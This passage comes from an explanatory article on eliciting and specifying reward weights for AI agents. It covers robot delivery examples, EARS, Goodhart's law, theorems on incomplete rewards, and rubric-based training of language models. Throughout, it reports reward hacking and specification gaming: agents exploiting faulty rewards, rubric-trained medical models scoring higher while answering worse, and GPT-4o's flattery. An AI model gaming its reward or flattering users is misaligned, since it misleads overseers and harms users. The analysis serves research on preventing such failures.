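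Asking the managers whether they would rather avoid a near miss or save five minutes would have exposed the mistake. They would choose to avoid the near miss, which is impossible if a near miss is worth less than four minutes. But every remaining set of weights implies the opposite choice, so the program skips the question as redundant. Decision analysts ask redundant questions like this one on purpose.

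Answers can also conflict without anyone having made a mistake. If the managers mind near misses more on trips that have already delayed people, no weighted sum will fit their answers. A program that asks only questions whose answers it can't yet predict will not detect this, and will fit a single exchange rate to the answers anyway.

Market researchers had already run into the problem of wrong answers. Toubia, Hauser and Garcia (2007), in *Probabilistic Polyhedral Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis*, explain that an earlier version of their method also kept the region from becoming empty, and that one wrong answer could trap the estimate at the edge of the wrong region. That version beat other ways of choosing questions when people made few errors, but not when they made many.

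Their solution was to treat each answer as possibly wrong. If people choose correctly 90% of the time between two options, an answer makes the weights that agree with it nine times as likely as those that don't, but rules none out, so later answers can outweigh a mistake. In simulations covering 16 conditions, questions chosen this way gave results at least as accurate as those from the strict version in every condition, and significantly more accurate in nine.

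The evidence from real people is weaker. The researchers had 2,255 wine enthusiasts choose between hypothetical bottles and then rank six cases of wine, which most of them had a chance of winning. Among Australians and New Zealanders, the correlation between predicted and actual rankings was 0.48 with the error-tolerant questions and 0.45 with a standard set that did not adapt to each person. Among Americans, the correlations were 0.30 and 0.29. Only 204 people, whom a programming error had put in the wrong group, tried both the strict and the tolerant versions. The tolerant one did better, but the group was too small for the difference to be significant.

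Shi and Knox's method would be easy to repair. After the program has finished, the analyst could ask the managers five or six questions whose answers it has already inferred. If any of the managers' answers differ from the inferred ones, the analyst should review the earlier answers with them before training anything.

### Letting a language model propose the attributes

*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) uses language models for more of the work. Its method, EARS, is for tasks where running a partly trained agent is slow or dangerous, so designers cannot collect real trajectories for people to compare.

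EARS starts with a short task description and a list of what the agent can observe. One copy of a language model plays a stakeholder and another plays a facilitator. Following a fixed series of prompts, they discuss what people might want, discard whatever the agent cannot measure, and write a short program to calculate each remaining attribute. They also estimate the range of each attribute's total over a whole run.

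The second stage generates outcomes by picking a random level for each attribute within its range. It finds the pair of outcomes whose ranking is most uncertain under the current weights, gets an answer, updates the weights and repeats. The two outcomes differ in at most two attributes, which should make them easier to compare, as in the trade-off method. The version that assumes error-free answers also looks for pairs whose ranking differs among the surviving weights, so it has the same blind spot as Shi and Knox's method.

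The ranges are a weak point because, for most attributes, a model sets them by multiplying the limits for one step by the number of steps. If the delivery robot took 200 steps and could have one near miss at each, the range would be 0 to 200 instead of 0 to 5, and the average imagined trip would have 100 near misses. If the managers' preferences were a weighted sum at every level, their answers about such trips would still give the right exchange rates. But nobody has experience of a trip like that, and a rate that holds between 60 and 140 near misses may not hold between zero and one.

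### Results in three simulators

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested EARS on three simulated tasks from Pan and colleagues' work on misspecified rewards: setting pandemic lockdown rules, giving insulin to a patient with diabetes, and controlling some of the cars on a highway. Each task had two "true" rewards for EARS to recover. For insulin, one reward concerned health risks and the other concerned the cost of treatment. For the pandemic, the two rewards differed only in whether they included the political cost of tightening rules when few people were infected.

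In the main test, the language model Gemini 3 answered the comparisons after reading a description of what a stakeholder wanted. Another model had written the description from a summary of the true reward, in the style of a careful person who doesn't know the formula. In the alternative method, Gemini wrote the reward itself from the same description. The researchers repeated both methods with a more detailed description that included exchange rates from the true formula.

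The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient measures how closely each reward's ranking matches the true reward's, with 1 being a perfect match. The table gives averages over three runs.

| True reward | Ordinary description, written directly | Ordinary description, EARS | Detailed description, written directly | Detailed description, EARS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insulin, health risks | 0.27 | 0.85 | 0.21 | 0.84 |
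| Insulin, cost | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Pandemic, no political cost | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Traffic, speed with safe gaps and comfort | 0.27 | About 0 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Traffic, speed only | 0.94 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

The pandemic reward that included political cost was hard for both methods. With the ordinary description, neither ranked the trajectories well, and their scores differed by 0.06, less than the statistical uncertainty. With the detailed description, EARS reached 0.32.

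The largest gain was for insulin and health risks, where EARS raised the score from 0.27 to 0.85. Three runs are limited evidence for this gain, because the directly written rewards varied widely between runs, with a standard error of 0.29 on their score of 0.27. But the detailed description produced almost the same gap with less variation, so the improvement is unlikely to be luck. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that EARS uses far more calls to a language model.

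In the traffic task, EARS with the ordinary description did worse than direct prompting and produced a ranking almost unrelated to the true one. The goal in that description is "a sweet spot" between speed, smoothness and safe gaps. The true reward gives the penalty for unsafe gaps a tenth of the weight of the speed term, which nobody could guess from the description. The missing figure can't fully explain the poor result, though, because the detailed description includes it and EARS still scored only 0.20.

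Ordinary descriptions of priorities leave out the amounts. A manager might say that safety is twice as important as speed, for example, without saying how much safety is being compared with how much speed. A language model that answers comparisons from such a description has to invent the exchange rates, and the weights will fit its answers well even if the stakeholder would have answered differently.

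### What the ranking scores measure

The researchers also tested EARS with answers calculated from the true reward in place of human answers. With 2,000 noisy answers, EARS scored 0.74 and 0.71 on the two insulin rewards. The scores fell to 0.44 and 0.07 when the researchers skipped the language models' discussion and used the simulator's raw variables as attributes, so a short list of sensible attributes clearly helped. A person would need more than five hours to make 2,000 comparisons at ten seconds each.

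These scores are probably too high, because information from the test got into the answers. The true reward needs a step-by-step record, but an imagined outcome has only totals. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues therefore built a substitute that could evaluate totals, and fitted it to the true ranking of the same 500 trajectories they later used for scoring. The results in the table do not have this problem, because the language model produced those answers from a description.

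EARS also needed no more answers than two methods that learned from real trajectories, and often fewer. But those methods fitted neural networks to the simulator's raw variables, while EARS fitted a few weights to attributes designed for the task. The comparison doesn't show whether imagined outcomes are as informative as real ones, because the advantage may have come from the attributes.

A more basic limitation of every score is that nobody trained an agent on a reward that EARS had produced. The 500 trajectories came from agents at various stages of training on the true reward. The researchers considered training on the EARS rewards to require too many resources, and argued that ranking many trajectories tests a reward more fully than examining one agent's behaviour.

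If a reward is meant to be used, the harder test is how an agent trained on it behaves. Suppose the recorded trips came from delivery robots trained on a reward that penalized pedestrian delay, and the trips with long delays also happened to have many near misses. A new reward with no term for delay would rank those trips almost perfectly. But a robot trained on the new reward could learn to avoid near misses by stopping in the middle of the pavement, which the recorded robots had no reason to do.

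Ranking known outcomes also reveals little about how a reward handles risk. Both true insulin rewards subtract 10¹³ if the patient dies. A learned reward that ranked every death last would score perfectly on comparisons between death and survival, even if its penalty for death were small enough to make risking the patient's life worthwhile. Muslimani and colleagues' coefficient can include gambles, but this test used only single trajectories.

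No human answered any of the comparisons. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues leave open whether people can reason sensibly about outcomes that could never happen, and suggest a study with experts in each field. Such a study could give some participants realistic ranges and others EARS's ranges, and repeat some trade-offs in a different form. If the experts' exchange rates changed with the range, as they did for Fischer's participants, the weights would depend on limits a language model guessed.

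## Wrong weights and missing objectives under strong optimization

Researchers call a reward *hackable* if it ever scores a truly worse policy above a truly better one. If the agent has enough policies to choose from, almost any mistake in the weights makes a reward hackable. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that we cannot tell from hackability alone whether the resulting policy is beneficial, harmful or catastrophic. The managers of the delivery robot need to know how far their true score can fall once the robot has found the behaviour with the highest reward.

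### A limit on the harm from wrong weights

Suppose the list of attributes is complete and each attribute's value always lies between 0 and 1. V is the managers' true score, with weights w, and V′ is the score in the reward, with weights w′. The robot finds policy b, which has the highest V′, but the managers would have preferred policy a. Their loss is V(a) − V(b).

Since b has at least as high a reward as a, adding V′(b) − V′(a) to the loss cannot make it smaller. Therefore

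loss ≤ V(a) − V(b) + V′(b) − V′(a) = Σ (wᵢ − w′ᵢ)(vᵢ(a) − vᵢ(b))

No attribute's value can differ by more than 1 between the two policies, so

loss ≤ |w₁ − w′₁| + |w₂ − w′₂| + … + |wₙ − w′ₙ|

The loss is at most the sum of the absolute errors in the weights.

The managers who kept their old weights after a new depot cut the range of trip times to 20–30 minutes used 0.50 for safety, 0.30 for speed and 0.20 for energy. The right weights were 0.59, 0.18 and 0.24. The errors are 0.09, 0.12 and 0.04, so the loss is at most about 0.25 on a scale where the worst trip scores 0 and the best scores 1.

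The real worst case is a little better. Only the ratios of the weights matter, so we can scale the managers' weights up to 0.59, 0.35 and 0.24 before comparing. After scaling, only the weight on speed is wrong, and the limit is 0.18. A robot reaches this limit if it causes three more near misses to save 10 minutes, when that saving is worth only one and a half near misses.

The formula has no term for how hard the robot optimizes. More training brings the robot closer to the highest reward, but no amount of training can push the loss past the limit.

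The limit is less reassuring if the available policies all have similar scores. If every policy the robot could learn scores between 0.70 and 0.90, a loss of 0.20 takes it from the best policy to the worst. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* gives an example of this, in which a small reward for an intermediate state keeps the agent there forever. The mistaken reward is a twentieth of the reward for the real goal, but the agent can reach the goal so rarely that pursuing it earns less per step on average than staying in the intermediate state.

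### Leaving the elicited range

Nothing in the reward keeps the attributes within the ranges that the managers considered. If an attribute can vary over ten times its range, its weight error counts ten times. Suppose the robot with the unadjusted weights could have up to 50 near misses instead of five, and take up to 60 minutes instead of 30. The limit on the loss rises from 0.25 to

10 × 0.088 + 4 × 0.124 + 0.035 = 1.41

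which is more than the whole distance between the worst and best trips in the interview. Even this assumes that the value functions are still straight lines out there.

A missing objective is an attribute with a weight of zero, so the same reasoning applies. Suppose the reward has the right coefficients for safety, speed and energy but omits pedestrian delay, which should have a weight of 0.20. If total delay could never exceed five minutes, the top of its range, the omission could reduce the true value by at most 0.20, which is about as bad as using the unadjusted weights. However, the reward doesn't penalize delay, so it gives the robot no reason to stay within five minutes, and the loss could be larger.

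Suppose the robot can save m minutes, up to 20, by pushing through crowds, which delays pedestrians by 0.1m² minutes in total. The managers' coefficients are 0.012 for a minute of trip time and 0.04 for a minute of delay, so the true score changes by 0.012m − 0.004m².

| Penalty per minute of delay | Minutes saved | Minutes of delay | Change in true score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 (correct) | 1.5 | 0.2 | +0.009 |
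| 0.02 | 3 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 6 | 3.6 | −0.07 |
| 0.004 | 15 | 22.5 | −0.72 |
| 0 (missing) | 20 | 40 | −1.36 |

Halving the penalty barely lowers the trip's value, and even a quarter of the correct penalty keeps the delay within the range the managers considered. Omitting the penalty lowers the value by more than the difference between their best and worst trips. The relation between speed and delay is invented, but the pattern is common when each further gain on one objective requires giving up more of another. A designer who suspects that an objective matters should therefore include it with a rough weight instead of waiting for an exact one. The weight can't be too rough, though, since a tenth of the correct penalty loses half as much value as omitting it.

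### Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) works out when an incomplete reward is certain to do harm. In the paper's model, the world has L attributes, and a person wants more of each. The robot's reward depends on only J of them, where J is less than L. Raising any attribute uses some of a limited resource, and each attribute has a minimum value. The robot gradually increases the reward it gets until it can get no more.

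Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Diversity and well-being are hard to measure, so the reward is revenue plus engagement. The table adds a floor of zero and assumes that revenue and engagement stay equal, as do diversity and well-being.

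| State | Revenue, engagement | Diversity, well-being | Reward | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 each | 7 each | 2 | 16 |
| Balanced | 5 each | 5 each | 10 | 20 |
| Late in training | 7 each | 1 each | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.07 each | 0 each | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the reward and true utility rise together, because the system started with too little revenue and engagement. True utility reaches its maximum of 20 in the balanced state, where the reward is 10. Further optimization raises the reward to 14.1 but lowers true utility to 14.1. The last step is especially wasteful, since it lowers true utility by 1.9 and raises the reward by only 0.14.

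Wrong weights do less damage in the same system. If the reward included all four attributes but gave revenue and engagement three times the weight of the others, the system would end with about 6.7 of each favoured attribute and 2.2 of each neglected one. True utility would be 17.9.

The paper's first theorem is that if the robot settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the reward is at its floor. If one were above its floor, the robot could lower it slightly and spend the freed resource on an attribute that the reward includes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that this result is unsurprising and need not be bad, because the floor may be tolerable.

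The second theorem covers how bad things can get, and it has two conditions:

- For every level of utility, the states that are both possible and at least that good form a *compact* set, which here means that the set does not stretch to infinity. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable.
- At least one missing attribute has a low enough floor.

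Under these conditions, a robot that fully optimizes any incomplete reward will eventually push utility below any given level, provided the floor is low enough for that level. This holds whichever attributes the reward includes and whichever optimization method the robot uses. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove a converse. If the first condition fails, a robot can optimize some incomplete reward forever while utility keeps returning to an acceptable level.

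So the unlimited loss comes from the assumption about floors. In the recommendation example with a floor of zero, the loss stops at 5.9. Removing the floor would not change this, because the example squares each attribute, so a negative amount of diversity would use up the resource just as a positive amount does. The loss can grow without limit only if making a neglected attribute worse keeps freeing something the robot can use.

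The assumption that objectives share a resource also matters. The managers left parcel damage out of the robot's reward because it happens in the warehouse, and training won't make the robot damage parcels there. An omitted objective is at risk when sacrificing it helps the robot with an objective in its reward, so the managers should look hardest for objectives that compete with speed and energy.

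### Goodhart's law

The recommendation system is an example of Goodhart's law, which Wang and colleagues state as the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about British monetary policy in 1975. A proxy can track what people want in ordinary cases but fail in unusual ones. Optimization favors the highest-scoring cases, which are often unusual.

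Goodhart's law does not predict how much harm will follow. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation* (2025) treats the true goal as the proxy plus an error, and studies what happens to the goal as the proxy becomes very high. It distinguishes four outcomes, ranging from the goal rising towards its maximum along with the proxy to the goal falling to its minimum.

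*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that the worst outcome is a plausible default for general-purpose AI under continued optimization. Nobody can find the breaking point in advance, so the paper proposes limiting how strongly developers optimize. The argument holds only if the features missing from the proxy can get worse without limit, much as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem requires low floors. A delivery robot's effect on pedestrians probably has a floor, since someone will eventually move a robot that blocks the pavement, but that floor could still be far worse than the managers would accept.

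### Nine misspecified rewards

In 2022, Pan and colleagues tested nine faulty rewards in an Atari game and in simulations of traffic, a pandemic and insulin treatment. They trained models of very different sizes on each reward and checked whether the true reward fell as the models became more capable.

| Type of error | Rewards tested | Rewards that caused misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Misweighting | 4 | 1 |
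| Ontological (wrong quantity) | 4 | 3 |
| Scope (too small an area) | 1 | 1 |

The nine hand-built cases do not establish that wrong weights are safer than other errors. They are not a sample of the mistakes designers make, and the errors were not comparable in size. A reward with a slightly low penalty should do less harm than one with the wrong goal.

Two of the three harmful cases categorized as ontological were also missing an objective. The pandemic reward ignored political cost, and the insulin reward measured health risk but not the cost of treatment. Larger models lowered the patient's risk by giving more insulin, and the extra insulin cost more than the emergency visits it prevented. In the third case, the traffic reward based on average speed, the only problem was a wrong measure.

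Even the count of one in four for wrong weights is uncertain. In the Atari game Riverraid, a plane should survive while moving smoothly, and the faulty reward put too little weight on smoothness. The summary table reports no misalignment for this reward, but a graph elsewhere in the paper shows the true reward rising and then falling as training continues. The table and graph are consistent if the table covers only the effect of larger models. It seems to, since the researchers mainly varied model size and used training time as a further check. If longer training also counts, two of the four misweighted rewards caused misalignment.

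The traffic results are ambiguous in a similar way. The summary table lists misalignment for one of the two misweighted traffic rewards. In a separate set used to test anomaly detectors, one of the researchers labelled 7 of 10 policies "problematic" under one misweighted traffic reward and 9 of 12 under another. The researcher based these labels on how each policy's true reward compared with the others', so a "problematic" policy was not necessarily worse than an untrained one.

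Two other findings do not depend on the categories. The faulty and true rewards were positively correlated in most of the tasks, including some where the agent exploited the difference between them. In four of the five cases of misalignment, the true reward dropped suddenly once models passed a certain size. A designer who checks a reward by training a small model may therefore see nothing wrong.

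### Newer experiments

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) comes closer to a controlled comparison of errors. The researchers trained a small language model to answer medical questions. Its reward was a weighted sum over a rubric, a written list of criteria that another model checked. They then graded the answers on separate criteria written by physicians, such as whether an answer clearly says the patient needs emergency care. They tried several repairs, each starting from the same faulty reward.

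| Reward used in training | Score on the physicians' criteria |
|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum with new weights | 25.3 |
| Weighted sum with a missing criterion added | 34.2 |
| Same criteria, in groups where all must hold | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups with conditions for failure | 36.8 |
| Rewritten groups plus the missing criterion | 43.1 |

Training raised the model's score on rubrics like the ones it was trained on but more than halved its score on the physicians' criteria. Tripling the weight of critical criteria and removing the points for formatting and duplicates didn't help. Adding one criterion, that the answer should address the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking, recovered 8.2 of the 28.1 points lost. Each trained score is an average of three runs.

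This agrees with the argument that a missing objective matters more than inexact weights, but the test favoured the added criterion because that criterion covers nearly the same things as the physicians' criteria. The researchers also tried only one new set of weights, chosen by a simple rule, and weights from a careful interview might have done better.

Changing the reward's formula helped at least as much as adding the criterion. In a weighted sum, a model that misses the most important decision can make up the points by mentioning many minor things. Wrong weights, missing criteria and the wrong formula are therefore separate faults, and fixing one can leave the others in place.

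Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, attribute more of the problem to what rubrics leave out. In one of their medical experiments, AI judges using the rubric preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions, while the same kinds of judges without the rubric preferred the original model's on 78.4%. In the rubrics they examined, 90.2% of the weight rewarded an answer for containing something, and only 8.6% went to checking that it was correct or avoided something undesirable. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. The paper describes its evidence for this explanation as correlational.

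*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* disputes their explanation and attributes the loss to the weighted sum. Its results support both views, since adding the missing criterion alone recovered 8.2 points, rewriting the groups alone recovered 10.8, and doing both recovered 17.1.

### Updating the reward during training

Designers can also respond to an incomplete reward by updating it as the agent's behaviour changes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's *sensitivity* as the utility gained by spending a little more of the resource on it. In the recommendation example, an attribute at level s has a sensitivity of 1/(2s). At the start, this is 0.5 for revenue and engagement and 0.07 for diversity and well-being.

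Their third theorem is that if the reward lists the J most sensitive attributes, a small enough gain in reward is also a gain in true utility. A person can therefore let the robot work for a while, look at the result, and update the list. Repeating this guarantees improvement until the J + 1 most sensitive attributes are equally sensitive, as long as the robot changes the world slowly relative to how often the person checks. For the recommendation system, the person should start with revenue and engagement and stop at the balanced state.

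The theorem assumes that the robot is efficient, so it never sacrifices a missing attribute without using the freed resource. The guarantee doesn't hold for a robot that might wreck community well-being for a trivial gain in revenue. With such a robot, the best guaranteed result is no gain, which comes from switching it off immediately.

The person also has to be able to judge all the attributes, including the ones missing from the reward. Updating therefore helps most with objectives that people can recognize but cannot easily measure, and it does not help with harm that nobody notices. It also helps with some objectives that people forgot. Bond and colleagues' participants left about half of their relevant objectives off their lists, but could often recognize them when prompted.

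Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested repeatedly updating a reward learned from comparisons. In each of four rounds, they collected new comparisons of the latest model's answers, retrained the reward on them and trained the model again. A much larger model stood in for human judges. The gap between the learned reward and the judge's preferences tended to shrink with each round. For most versions of the procedure, performance improved little after the third round, and the model still exploited the reward to some extent after the fourth.

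Keeping the comparisons from every round worked much better than the alternatives. Restarting from the original model each round was also more reliable, because models that continued from an earlier round often failed to recover from bad behavior they had learned. If the robot's managers add pedestrian delay to the reward, retraining the robot from the beginning may therefore be safer than correcting its existing behavior.

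A designer can also add a penalty for each exploit after discovering it. In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026), an agent trained on a faulty cleaning reward found two ways to game it. Penalizing both behaviours removed them from the final policy and restored much of the true performance. The designers had built the small world and knew its true reward, which made it unusually easy to find out what to penalize.

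### Limiting side effects

If the robot kept every missing attribute unchanged, any gain in reward would be a gain in true utility. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove this too, but such a strict rule can leave the robot with no way to increase its reward. The recommendation system starts with diversity and well-being at 7 each, which leaves only enough of the resource for 1 each of revenue and engagement. If the system must not reduce diversity or well-being, true utility stays at 16.

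Combining this rule with regular updates works much better. At each update, the person lists only the most and least sensitive attributes, and the robot holds the others fixed. The system first trades diversity for revenue until both are at 5, which raises utility to 18. It then does the same with well-being and engagement and reaches the maximum of 20. Under the model's assumptions, this procedure always converges to the best possible state.

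In practice, a designer can't tell a robot to hold fixed things that nobody has written down, so researchers have proposed penalizing changes to the world as a whole. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell cite a 2017 proposal by Armstrong and Levinstein for a large penalty on the difference between the world with the AI and the world as it would be without it. Such a penalty can discourage harms the designer forgot, but it also discourages useful changes. Its size is another weight that someone has to choose, and it is hard to ask managers what one unit of "change" is worth.

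A related approach is to penalize the agent for departing from a policy that people already trust. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) tested this in several environments, including Pan and colleagues' traffic, pandemic and insulin simulations. Keeping the agent in the situations that the trusted policy usually visits was more effective than keeping its choice of actions close to the trusted policy's, which was not enough to prevent reward hacking. For example, a delivery robot can act like a trusted one at almost every step but, after a few different turns, block a pavement that the trusted robot never uses.

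### Treating the reward as evidence

The approaches so far treat the reward as the robot's goal and try to correct or restrain it. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) suggests that the robot should instead treat the reward as evidence of what its designer wants. A designer chooses a reward that works well in the situations they have in mind, so the reward is informative about what they want in those situations but much less so in others.

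In their model, the designer is more likely to choose a reward if it leads to good behaviour in the training environment:

P(stated reward | true weights w) ∝ exp(β × average true score)

The average true score is what the behaviour produced by the stated reward would earn in training if w were the true weights. A larger β means a more competent designer. The robot then uses Bayes' rule to infer from the stated reward which weights the designer might have meant.

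Suppose the delivery robot trained only on streets without dropped kerbs, so its reward has no penalty for blocking one. Any penalty would have led to the same behaviour in training, so the robot can't conclude from the missing penalty that blocking a dropped kerb is acceptable. It might consider penalties of 0, 0.04 and 0.10 equally likely. If waiting on a dropped kerb would save five minutes, worth 0.06, a robot that uses the average penalty of 0.047 will wait there, but one that plans for the worst case of 0.10 will wait somewhere else.

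Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the worst case for this reason. Maximizing the expected reward is the same as using the average weights, so it ignores how uncertain the robot is. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a similar example with a reward inferred from data. An agent using the average estimate values a route across an unfamiliar tile at 8.0 and the way around at 5.2, so it crosses. When the agent subtracts two standard deviations for uncertainty, the value of crossing falls to 2.7, so it goes around. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) applies caution during training instead, so that the agent learns less from rewards that are likely to be wrong.

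Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested inverse reward design in a grid world called Lavaland. The designer's training maps had dirt and grass, but 5% of each test map was lava, which the stated reward did not penalize. Robots that optimized the stated reward literally often drove into the lava, while robots using inverse reward design mostly avoided it. The method also worked when the robot had only raw sensor readings and no lava detector. It was less successful when the stated reward relied on a program that sorted each square into one of the known terrain types. The robot then had to find a linear reward that explained behaviour based on those categories, which was harder than working from a reward defined on the raw readings.

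This caution also makes the robot avoid new situations that are good, such as finding an unexpected pot of gold. The researchers suggest that it could ask the designer about unfamiliar situations instead. Their method also uses linear rewards, and it can find the true reward only if the robot considers a reward close to it. The designers in the experiments were simulated, so their mistakes may have been simpler than those of real people.

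Inverse reward design and formal elicitation could work well together, because the ranges recorded in an interview show where the weights apply. If the managers considered only trips with up to five near misses, the robot could treat the coefficient as uncertain for trips with more, and avoid those trips or ask about them.

The method is less useful for objectives that the designer overlooked in familiar situations. It assumes that the stated reward leads to good behaviour in training. If trial robots regularly held up queues of pedestrians and the managers left the reward unchanged, the robot would treat this as evidence that the managers don't mind the queues.

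## Learned reward models and weighted rubrics

The delivery robot's penalty for near misses depends on a program that counts them from video. If the program detects only half of them, the average penalty for a real near miss falls from 0.08 to 0.04. A near miss is then equivalent to 3.3 minutes of trip time instead of 6.7, although nobody has changed the weights. The robot may also learn which near misses the program fails to detect, such as those behind the robot, and it receives no penalty for them.

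Language models have this problem with nearly every attribute. No instrument measures helpfulness, so developers train a *reward model* to predict how people would judge an answer, or have a model grade the answer against a rubric. Each weight then multiplies a prediction, which has no natural unit and can contain errors that the language model learns to exploit during training.

### Weights hidden in comparisons

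Most reward models learn from people's choices between two answers to the same question. The usual formula is

P(first answer chosen) = 1 / (1 + exp(r₂ − r₁))

where r₁ and r₂ are the scores the model gives the two answers. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the choices. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, writes that this at best compresses many dimensions of preference into one number.

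People's choices imply weights, even though nobody states them. Suppose people choose an answer with one more correct fact over an otherwise identical answer 73% of the time, and a friendly answer over an otherwise identical plain one 62% of the time. The formula turns these percentages into score differences of about 1 and 0.5, so the extra fact counts about twice as much as the friendliness.

These hidden weights also depend on what people notice. If tired raters spot the extra fact only half the time and guess the rest of the time, they choose the better answer in about 62% of comparisons. The reward model then gives the fact and the friendliness equal weight, even though the raters' priorities haven't changed. Raters answering a swing-weighting question would not have to spot the fact, because the question would name it.

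The users whose ratings encouraged GPT-4o's flattery were giving overall judgments of this kind. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news account of the episode, reports that the model seemed slightly off to some of OpenAI's testers, but the company released it because it did well in user tests. The testers' instructions covered tone and style but did not mention flattery. A developer who discovers such a fault cannot lower the weight on flattery, because the reward model has no such number. The developer has to collect new comparisons or add a separate signal.

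### One scorer for each attribute

Scoring each attribute separately makes the weights visible. Companies rarely publish theirs, but *PoEM* (2026), a study of how to predict the results of training, does. It combines the helpfulness and safety scores from ArmoRM, a reward model with a separate output for each attribute, using weights of 0.5 and 0.5, 0.75 and 0.25, or 0.25 and 0.75. These round numbers give the experiment a range of trade-offs, so they don't express anyone's preferences.

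Such weights mean little unless we know how much each score varies. For example, helpfulness scores might typically vary by 2 points between answers and safety scores by 0.5.

| | Helpfulness | Safety | Safety, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated weight | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Typical spread | 2 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Weight times spread | 1 | 0.25 | 2.5 |

Safety has half the stated weight but only 20% of the influence on which answer wins. If an engineer installs a safety scorer that makes the same judgments on a scale ten times as wide, safety's share of the influence rises to 71%. A software update alone can therefore cause the same mistake that people make in an elicitation interview when they ignore ranges.

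*MO-GRPO* (2025) found this problem in GRPO, a common training algorithm that samples several answers to each question and reinforces those with above-average rewards. When developers add several rewards together, GRPO favours whichever varies most. The paper proposes normalizing each reward by its own spread before adding them.

Dividing each score by its current spread makes the units irrelevant, but the scale is then local, meaning that it depends on the responses being scored. If training makes unsafe answers rare and the spread of safety scores falls from 0.5 to 0.1, each point of safety counts five times as much. A designer can instead measure the spread once, as *PoEM* does for its simpler rewards using 36,000 responses. The designer can then show people examples of low and high scores and ask how much moving from one to the other is worth.

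In *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Mu, Luan and Jia (2025) learn the attribute scores themselves from comparisons. In each comparison, a teacher says which of two behaviours is better under a given set of weights. The reward model learns one score per objective, and the agent takes the weights as an input. In an energy-management task and a driving task, this agent did better than one trained on the true reward.

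Someone still has to supply the weights. The method may also be hard for people to use, because a question such as "Which trip is better if safety has a weight of 0.5 and speed 0.3?" leaves out the ranges of safety and speed.

### Points in a rubric

HealthBench, a medical benchmark that OpenAI released in 2025, is the best-known large rubric. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), which introduces a Chinese counterpart, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for its 5,000 conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation. Each criterion is worth up to 10 points if it describes something desirable, or as low as −10 if it describes something harmful. A model marks each criterion as met or unmet, and the conversation's score is the sum of the points for the criteria met, divided by the total positive points available. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026)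 explains that every conversation therefore counts equally, regardless of how many criteria it has.

HealthBench was built for testing, but developers also use rubrics for training. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had language models write a rubric for each of about 40,000 medical and scientific questions, usually from a reference answer. The models labelled every criterion Essential, Important, Optional or Pitfall. The researchers set the weights for these labels by hand at 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9, respectively, and rewarded each answer according to the share of the total weight it earned.

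Rubric writers usually assign points by importance. Under the rules for *PanCanBench* (2026), on pancreatic cancer, each item gets a value reflecting its importance. In *PRBench*, Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) gave 182 legal and financial professionals more guidance, having them first choose one of six levels and then a number within it. A criterion gets 8 to 10 points if an answer would fail without it, 4 to 7 if it materially improves the answer, and 1 to 3 if it is a nice extra. Independent experts agreed with 93.9% of the criteria, but they were checking whether the criteria were valid, which is easier to agree on than exact points.

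A yes-or-no criterion has a range, from unmet to met, so its points are less ambiguous than importance ratings for "safety" or "speed". However, "unmet" can cover very different outcomes. An answer that fails the criterion "recommends the correct dose" may give no dose or a dangerous one.

Dividing by the total also changes what a point is worth. A 10-point criterion is half the score if the rubric has 20 positive points and a tenth if it has 100. This doesn't affect how answers to the same question rank, but 10 points can be worth more on one question than on another.

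### Criteria that overlap

In one of Gunjal and colleagues' examples, the question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give over four hours to a patient with severely acidic blood. According to the reference answer, a full correction would take 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but the recommended dose is about 150 mEq because correcting too fast is dangerous. Here is the rubric with the weights used for training.

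| Criterion | Label | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula | Essential | 1.0 |
| Shows the steps of the calculation | Important | 0.7 |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | Important | 0.7 |
| Recommends about 150 mEq | Essential | 1.0 |
| Explains why the correction is only partial | Important | 0.7 |
| Mentions the risk of correcting too fast | Pitfall | 0.9 |
| Interprets the base deficit | Optional | 0.3 |

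The first three criteria all concern the calculation, and the fifth and sixth are nearly identical to each other. The calculation is a means to finding the dose, which is what matters to the patient. Yet an answer that does the arithmetic and then recommends the full 780 could earn up to 2.4 of the 5.3 points (45%), compared with 2.6 (49%) for one that recommends 150 and explains the danger but leaves out the arithmetic.

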